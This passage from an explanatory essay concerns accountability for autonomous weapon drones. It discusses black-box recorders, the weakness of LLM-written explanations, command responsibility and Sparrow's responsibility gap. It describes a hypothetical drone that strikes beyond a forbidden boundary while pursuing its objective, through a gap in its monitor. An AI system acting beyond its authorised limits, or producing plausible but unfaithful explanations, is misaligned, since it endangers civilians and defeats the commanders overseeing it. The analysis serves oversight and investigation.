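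They still have to look for signs of interference, such as a mismatch between the satellite position and the motion sensors, or a forged order that appears in the drone's radio log but not in the operator's. They find neither. The first ending is therefore a misidentification. The second is a breach committed in pursuit of an objective, and a gap in the monitor allowed it.

### What the drone has to record

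Aircraft carry flight recorders to help investigators find the cause of an accident, and roboticists have proposed an equivalent called an ethical black box. In *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022) drafted an open standard for a black box that records sensor data, control decisions and the commands sent to the robot's moving parts, but a weapon's black box needs to record more.

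| Record | What it lets investigators do |
|---|---|
| The order as loaded, with the time of loading | Establish what the drone had permission to do |
| Software version and settings | Replay the right program |
| Unprocessed pictures and other sensor data | Check labels and test other causes |
| Match scores, and each decision by the monitor | Find the step that went wrong |
| Satellite position and motion-sensor position | Detect false signals |
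| Messages sent and received, and the state of the link | Tell a disobeyed order from one that never arrived |
| Commands to the firing circuit | Separate a software decision from an electrical fault |
| The operator's display and orders | Establish what she knew |

Recorders usually save space by overwriting old data. According to *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), an aircraft recorder typically holds 17 to 25 hours of data and a car recorder as little as 30 seconds. Thirty seconds would be too short for the road mission, because the jamming began seven minutes before the shot. But storing every picture unprocessed takes a lot of space. A colour picture of 1920 by 1080 pixels takes about 6.2 megabytes, so 25 a second for 40 minutes would fill 373 gigabytes. A sensible compromise is to compress most of the video and keep unprocessed pictures for the ten seconds around each proposed shot,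 which takes about 1.6 gigabytes each time. The unprocessed pictures are needed because compression can shift a match score from 0.89 to 0.91.

The road mission's drones fire missiles and fly home, but a drone that is itself the bomb usually destroys its recorder, and jamming may stop it from sending a copy first. Its owners still have the order and the software, and they can tell from the crater where it struck. They can prove it if the drone struck outside its assigned area, but without the pictures they may never learn why it chose that vehicle. A second drone sent to watch would help, as would an armoured memory unit, though the armour would add weight. The investigators in Zaporizhzhia could read the unencrypted computers of unexploded drones, but others can't count on finding those.

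No treaty on autonomous weapons requires any of this. The UN expert group's December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), called for effective internal mechanisms to investigate and report incidents that may violate the law of war. A later draft also required traceability and explainability. ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep both requirements, but the final report in September left them out, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). In an automatic transcript of United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair also says he had cut another paragraph, apparently the one on investigations, to its essence to avoid interfering in states' internal matters.

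The chair's summary in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* lists measures on accountability and a requirement that people be able to understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects. But a maker could meet that requirement by supplying a good manual, without fitting a recorder.

### Why the weapon's own explanation is weak evidence

Suppose the maker adds a language model that writes a report after each shot, and the report on the timber lorry reads, "The vehicle carried a launch tube." The model wrote this from the log after the classifier had run. It would give a plausible reason whether or not that reason had led to the classifier's result. Even if one model had both chosen the target and written the report, the report would be a separate output, not a record of how the model made the choice.

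The investigators can test the explanation by removing the load and replaying the scene. If the drone still fires, the explanation is wrong. If it holds fire, the replay has established the cause, and the explanation has only helped them decide faster where to look.

A record made during the decision is much better evidence. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) proposes logging the internal states of a robot's ethical governor so that an investigator can find out exactly why it decided wrongly. Such logging is realistic for written rules, where the log might show a bus at 120 m and a rule requiring 200 m. A learned classifier's internal state may be millions of numbers, and recording them all still doesn't explain why a timber lorry scored 0.93. The paper also says that nobody has settled which data to record, how often, or over what period.

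Logs can mislead too, as the spoofed drone's did, so the investigators need at least one record from outside the drone.

### Who may answer for each class

Answering for a shot can mean explaining it, losing a command, standing trial or paying compensation. Each has its own standard of proof, and much of the fault in these cases falls well short of a crime.

| Class | People who may answer | What it depends on |
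|---|---|---|
| Discretion | Commander | Whether the attack she permitted was lawful |
| Over-wide grant | Commander, and the staff who advised her | Whether they could have foreseen the result |
| Misidentification | Commander, tester or maker; the operator if she approved the shot | Whether the reported error rate was honest and the conditions matched the tests |
| Breach through fault or interference | Maker, tester or maintenance crew | Whether a routine check or second sensor would have caught it |
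| Breach through pursuit of an objective | Maker, tester, or the officials who approved the weapon | Whether anyone tested the limits with a tempting target beyond them |
| Failure to fire | Whoever set the threshold or maintained the weapon | Whether the drone followed a recorded reason |

The commander can also be answerable in any row if she knew of the defect and launched anyway. The operator had no contact with the drones in either ending, so she answers for neither shot. The state is answerable in every row because it fielded the weapon.

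### Command responsibility without a guilty subordinate

Armies and courts already have a doctrine for holding superiors to account for what others do. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, a military commander is criminally responsible for crimes by forces under her effective control only if she knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that they were committing crimes or about to, and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures in her power to prevent or punish the crimes or refer them to the authorities. If her soldiers shoot prisoners and she hears of it and does nothing, she is liable for failing to punish them. If they do it again, she is also liable for failing to prevent the second shooting.

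Command responsibility applies only if a subordinate has committed a crime. A drone can't commit one, because a crime such as attacking civilians requires a state of mind that no current weapon has. If drone 1 committed no crime, the commander can't have failed to prevent one, however carelessly she supervised it. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) concludes that command responsibility worsens the accountability deficit instead of resolving it. It adds that the delay between authorising an attack and carrying it out lets a commander deny knowing what the system did.

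The doctrine still applies when one of the people around the drone commits a crime. If a staff officer deliberately loaded a target profile that included ambulances, and the commander suspected it and did nothing, the officer has committed the crime that the doctrine requires. A prosecutor can also charge the commander for her own order, but that generally requires proof that she intended to attack civilians or, before some tribunals, that she recklessly accepted the risk. Ordinary carelessness with a drone is hard to prosecute as a war crime, though her army can discipline her for it.

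### Sparrow's responsibility gap

The philosopher Robert Sparrow drew a much broader conclusion in *Killer Robots* (2007), which imagines an aircraft run by a sophisticated artificial intelligence that bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. The machine makes no targeting error. It understands the situation and has reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden.

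He starts from the premise that a war can be just only if somebody can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He thinks that fighting without this accountability means treating the enemy like vermin. He accepts that nobody may be to blame for an occasional accident, but he rejects weapons whose nature typically prevents anyone from being responsible.

Sparrow then considers whether to blame the programmers, the commander or the machine. The programmers may have warned buyers that the machine could choose wrongly, and a machine that learns from experience may do things they could neither predict nor control. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. The commander accepted a risk, as she does when she fires artillery, but her orders don't determine which targets an autonomous machine chooses. Punishing the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer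 in a way that we would find morally compelling. Sparrow therefore thinks using such weapons is unfair either to their victims or to the officer who takes the blame.

He compares them with child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders don't fully control them but not mature enough to bear the blame themselves. He concedes that the autonomous weapons of his day were more like artillery.

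Some replies trace responsibility to the decision to send the weapon. Michael Robillard, in *What the present debate about autonomous weapons is getting wrong* (Uehiro Centre, 2017), argues that there are no killer robots, "just us". Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, spreads responsibility across the military chain of command instead of assigning it to one person. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest a "blank check", in which a sufficiently senior person accepts responsibility beforehand for whatever the machine does. This ensures that an identified person answers for the machine, and a general who has to sign may ask better questions about the tests. But signing doesn't give her control over the machine, so Sparrow could say that she has only agreed to be treated unfairly.

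The child-soldier comparison can also count against him. John Danaher, in IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, notes that the law has long had doctrines for people who direct others to bad ends. An adult who sends a child to plant a bomb is guilty of the bombing, even though the child might have wandered off. But these doctrines work best when the adult wanted the crime, and the commander of the road mission did not.

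A second reply is that the gap is mostly a lack of proof. People wrote the update, tested it and approved it, but without records nobody can show who knew what. In the Ukrainian-language opinion piece *Хто відповідає, коли автономний дрон помиляється*, Aviv Bar Zohar wants investigators to be able to identify the last meaningful human decision and compare what the weapon was permitted to do with what it did.

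The third reply is to hold the state responsible. Under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, the conduct of a state's organs, including its armed forces, counts as the state's own. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* argues that it therefore doesn't matter who or what carried out the attack. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof's proposal for "war torts" would similarly fill the responsibility gap by holding states, rather than individuals, responsible.

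### The replies applied to both endings

The first reply works well for the timber lorry. The commander knew that the software sometimes mistook civilian lorries for military ones, estimated how often, and launched the drones anyway. Sparrow's own comparison with artillery fits, since the commander accepted a known risk of hitting the wrong thing. She therefore answers for the driver's death even if she did nothing illegal. If the testers had never shown the software a timber lorry and still reported its error rate as valid for any road, a large share of the blame would shift to them, and the test records would prove what they had done.

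The third reply is too strong, because the state may not be liable. If the commander took every feasible precaution and made an honest mistake, there may have been no breach of the law of war, and without a breach the ordinary rules give the driver's family no right to compensation. The state can pay anyway, as armies sometimes do. A rule of liability without fault would require it to pay.

The shot past the northern edge is a harder case, because the commander had expressly forbidden it. Devitt sets out the usual conditions for moral responsibility, which require that a person could reasonably foresee the consequences of her decision. If nobody told the commander about the gliding update, she couldn't have foreseen this shot, and she has little more than a general duty to answer for the mission. If her staff had told her that the update was untested, she should have grounded the drones.

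Proof matters more here, because investigators need the update's history to find the engineer who left out the area check and the official who let the update through without a test. Otherwise they know only that the drone crossed a boundary and two farmers died. The third reply is also stronger than in the first ending. The articles on state responsibility attribute an organ's conduct to the state even if the organ exceeded its authority or went against instructions, so the state can't disown the shot by showing that the order forbade it. The state may still argue that an accident isn't a breach, but it would have to explain why it flew a drone with an untested update over people after telling them they were safe.

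The gap that Sparrow describes doesn't arise in either ending, since neither drone understood what it was doing. But part of his worry still applies, because each person's fault was small. The engineer overlooked one check, the official was in a hurry and the commander didn't ask. The punishments they deserve may add up to much less than two deaths seem to call for. State liability can compensate the families, but they may also want to know who was responsible and why. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* warns that a state could hold all the evidence needed to establish its responsibility and disclose none of it at home.

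### Narrow, correct or withdraw

Narrowing the grant of discretion is the right remedy if the grant was too wide. It can also be a stopgap after the timber lorry incident, until the maker has retrained the classifier and the testers have tested it on several hundred timber lorries.

Tightening the boundary won't help after the second ending, because a drone that ignored one boundary while gliding will ignore a tighter one too. The commander should withdraw every drone with that update until the maker has corrected the monitor and the testers have tried to get past it in every operating state. If she launches the same version the next morning, she can no longer claim that she couldn't have foreseen the result.

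How much one event should change her view of the other drones depends on its cause. A cracked lens on drone 2 gives her little reason to doubt the others. A missing check in shared software affects every drone that runs it, and no number of good flights outweighs that unless those flights included gliding near an edge. A misidentification gives her more reason for doubt than the lens but less than the missing check, because even good software makes some mistakes.

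Suppose that before the mission the commander was 90% sure that the classifier mislabels only one in 1,000 civilian vehicles on this road. She thought there was a 10% chance that the road was so unlike the test range that the rate is one in 50. The drones then encountered 20 civilian vehicles and mislabelled at least one.

| | One error in 1,000 | One error in 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Her estimate before | 90% | 10% |
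| Chance of at least one error in 20 vehicles | 2% | 33% |
| Her estimate after | 35% | 65% |

By Bayes' rule, the worse rate is now more likely. Her average estimate rises from 2.9 to about 13 errors per 1,000 vehicles, or from one error every 17 missions to one every four. The new estimate applies to all six drones and to any others that run the same software over similar roads.

Further evidence can bring the estimate down again. With these numbers, about 147 civilian vehicles in a row without an error would return her to 90% confidence, and the testers could take them from the drones' own recordings. They should be wary of doing only that, because if all 147 were hatchbacks, her confidence would return without the software being tested on long loads.

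The finding also has to reach other units. Reports of false missiles in Jordan never reached the Patriot crews in Kuwait before the 2003 invasion. Another commander flying the same drones over a forest road, where timber lorries are common, needs the result of this inquiry before her next launch.
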